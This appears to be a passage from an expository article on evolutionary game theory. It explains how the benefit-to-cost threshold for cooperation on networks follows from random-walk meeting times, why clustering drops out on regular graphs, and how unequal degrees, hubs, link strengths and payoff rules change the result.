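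Every player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this chain is a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, both inherited their strategy from the same ancestor. The sooner the walks tend to meet, the more time the two players spend with the same strategy.

Let t_n be the average time until two walkers meet if they start at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps, with one of the two, chosen at random, moving at a time. Selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

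$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1},$$

provided t_3 is larger than t_1. If it isn't, no benefit is large enough. A computer can find the meeting times by solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of players. For 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, this took 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop.

### Why clustering drops out

On a regular graph, where all players have degree k, we can work out the three times by hand. Two walkers who start at the same place take N steps on average to meet again. The first step always puts them one link apart, so t_1 = N − 1. Each further step in the starting walk then changes the meeting time by

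$$t_{n+1} = t_n - 1 + N \times (\text{chance that a walk of } n \text{ steps ends where it began}).$$

A walk of one step never ends where it began, so t_2 = N − 2. A walk of two steps returns with probability 1/k, so t_3 = N + N/k − 3. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists the same three values. The threshold is therefore

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}.$$

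The condition depends only on the size of the population and the number of neighbours. Triangles don't affect it, because a walk needs three steps to go round one, and the chance of returning after three steps first appears in t_4, which the condition does not contain.

With 1,000 players and eight neighbours each, the threshold is 998/123, or about 8.1. The threshold is the same for a ring, a lattice, a random regular graph, and every small-world network made by swapping links. The formula also explains why cooperators in the early tests needed a little more than b/c = k. With ten neighbours each, the threshold is 12.3 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500. If each player is linked to half the population or more, selection never favours cooperation.

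The chance of taking over is also the same on all these networks, to the accuracy of the theory:

$$\rho_C = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{\delta}{2N}\left[-c(N-2) + b\left(\frac{N}{k}-2\right)\right],$$

where δ is the strength of selection. With N = 1,000, k = 8, c = 1, b = 11 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance rises from 0.1% to about 0.118%. So even when selection favours cooperation, a single cooperator's strategy nearly always dies out.

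For other games, the condition depends on one number, σ. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that under weak selection a network affects which strategy wins only through σ. On the game plane, selection favours cooperation over defection when

$$T - S < \sigma.$$

In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and on a large regular graph with k neighbours per node and death-birth updating it is (k + 1)/(k − 1). With eight neighbours σ is 9/7, and cooperation is favoured in only 4% of the prisoner's dilemma square.

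This supports the threshold Morita found by analogy for the snowdrift game, where T − S = 2r. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, σ is 5/3, so cooperators should lose their majority at r = 5/6 (about 0.83), regardless of clustering.

### Why simulations still find an effect

The theory does not contradict the many simulations in which clustering mattered a great deal. It first calculates how strategies would be arranged if payoffs had no influence. It then calculates the small advantage that payoffs give one strategy in that arrangement by comparing the strategies of two players at a time.

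Stronger selection lets payoffs shape the arrangement of cooperators and defectors. The advance of cooperators along a ring, for example, involves several linked players at once and requires them to respond reliably to payoff differences. On the eight-neighbour lattice with imitation of the best, a straight border of cooperators advances when T − S is below 5/3. In the game with costs and benefits, this means b/c must exceed only 4, about half of what weak selection and death-birth updating require. The copying rules also differ, so selection strength may not explain the whole gap.

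Cameron and Cintrón-Arias found fewer cooperators on the small world than on the ring even under death-birth updating, but they used much stronger selection than the exact results assume. Under weak selection, the two networks would have had the same b/c threshold, about 4.0, if every player had kept four neighbours. That is below the b/c of 6 in their game.

The simulations approach the theory as selection weakens. In the phase diagrams for the Fermi rule, the highest temptation at which cooperators survived fell back to T = 1 as noise increased. The formula gives the same limit, since D is negative whenever S = 0 and T > 1. Roca and colleagues found that under weak selection, stag hunts and snowdrift games with the same T − S either both gained cooperators or both lost them. This fits the formula for the Fermi rule, in which D depends on S and T only through T − S.

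Allen and colleagues' thresholds are exact for weak selection, and they were still highly accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%, a figure measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The simulations used four kinds of network with 100 players each. Imitation of the best is at the opposite extreme from weak selection.

The theory also does not predict how long a strategy takes to spread. The total time until one strategy wins cancels out of the condition, so the condition does not account for faster spread, which was the main benefit of short paths in simulations.

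### Small worlds with unequal degrees

When degrees vary, the result is less tidy. On a large network where no player dominates, the threshold is approximately

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{1}{\bar p}.$$

Here p̄ is a weighted average, over players, of the chance that a player's randomly chosen neighbour would choose that player in return. On a regular graph, where every player has k neighbours, this chance is always 1/k. On other networks, the weights depend on how long two random walkers starting at the same player take to meet again. Triangles can affect that time, so clustering is certain to have no effect only when all players have the same degree.

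Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, including 100,000 small worlds that they built by adding links to a ring. In about 71% of all the networks, a large enough benefit could pass the threshold, and in these networks the threshold was always higher than the average degree. Adding shortcuts therefore makes cooperation harder, because it gives players more neighbours.

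Ordinary rewiring keeps the average degree fixed and makes degrees only mildly unequal. The threshold should then stay fairly close to the average degree, as it did in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations on random graphs, where degrees vary more. But the average degree doesn't determine it exactly. This table compares three large real networks with regular graphs of the same size and average degree:

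| Network | Players | Average degree | Threshold | Regular graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham Heart Study contacts | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 6.5 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Physics co-authors | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Two of these networks have the same average degree but clearly different thresholds. Allen and colleagues also found six-player networks whose thresholds differ even though their lists of degrees are identical.

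A wheel is a ring of players who are all linked to one central hub. No two players are more than two links apart, and an outer player has a clustering coefficient of 2/3, so the wheel has both properties of a small world. Its average degree is close to 4. Yet with averaged payoffs, b/c has to exceed 7.7 on a large wheel, compared with only 2 on a simple ring.

### Adding up or averaging

On a regular graph, adding up payoffs and averaging them give the same threshold. For other networks, Allen and colleagues give a second formula for added payoffs, which puts more weight on players with many neighbours. Their simulations included a small-world network of 80 players, tested with both added and averaged payoffs.

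Applying both formulas to very large networks with a single hub gives:

| Network | Averaged | Added up |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 7.7 | 5 |
| Star whose outer players are linked in pairs | 8 | 4 |
| Star | Never | Never |

Adding up payoffs makes cooperation easier on the first two networks, as it did in simulations with hubs. But b/c must still exceed the average degree, which is about 4 on the wheel and 3 on the star with pairs. Hubs therefore help cooperators much less here than under strong selection, where cooperation took over on scale-free networks.

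Cooperation fails on the plain star because defectors have the advantage in replacing the hub. When the hub dies, the outer players compete for its place. They have all received the same from the hub, but the cooperators' payoffs are lower by c. When an outer player dies, only the hub can replace it, so payoffs make no difference.

Maciejewski and colleagues found that under the Fermi rule, selection can favour cooperation on a star if players add up their payoffs. On regular graphs, death-birth updating can favour cooperation but the Fermi rule cannot, so which of the two rules favours cooperation more depends on the network.

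Even when two networks can be ranked by their thresholds, the ranking may mislead. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two populations of 50 with unequal degrees and concludes that the threshold is only a partial measure of how selection affects cooperation. Selection favours cooperation at a smaller benefit on the network with the lower threshold, but a cooperator there doesn't necessarily have the better chance of taking over at every larger benefit.

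### Other starting points, links and games

Later work relaxes several of these assumptions. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) allows any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Under birth-death updating, selection still never favours cooperation, wherever the cooperators start. For death-birth updating, the paper derives a formula that is easy to compute.

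Links can also differ in strength. Suppose every player has eight neighbours, and plays and copies one of them ten times as often as each of the others. In a large population with death-birth updating, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 2.7, compared with 8 when all links are equally strong. As the strong links get stronger, the threshold approaches 1, the point at which any cooperation with a net benefit can succeed.

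Two papers from 2026 apply the random-walk method to new kinds of behaviour. One of them, *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, adds comparisons between players and again obtains a threshold for b/c from meeting times. This threshold reduces to the classical one in a special case.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) lets the game change over time, on networks with links of any strength and with death-birth updating. Its calculations follow sets of three random walks as well as pairs. Clustering could matter again in such models even when everyone has the same number of neighbours, because how three walks meet can depend on whether the players they start from form a triangle.
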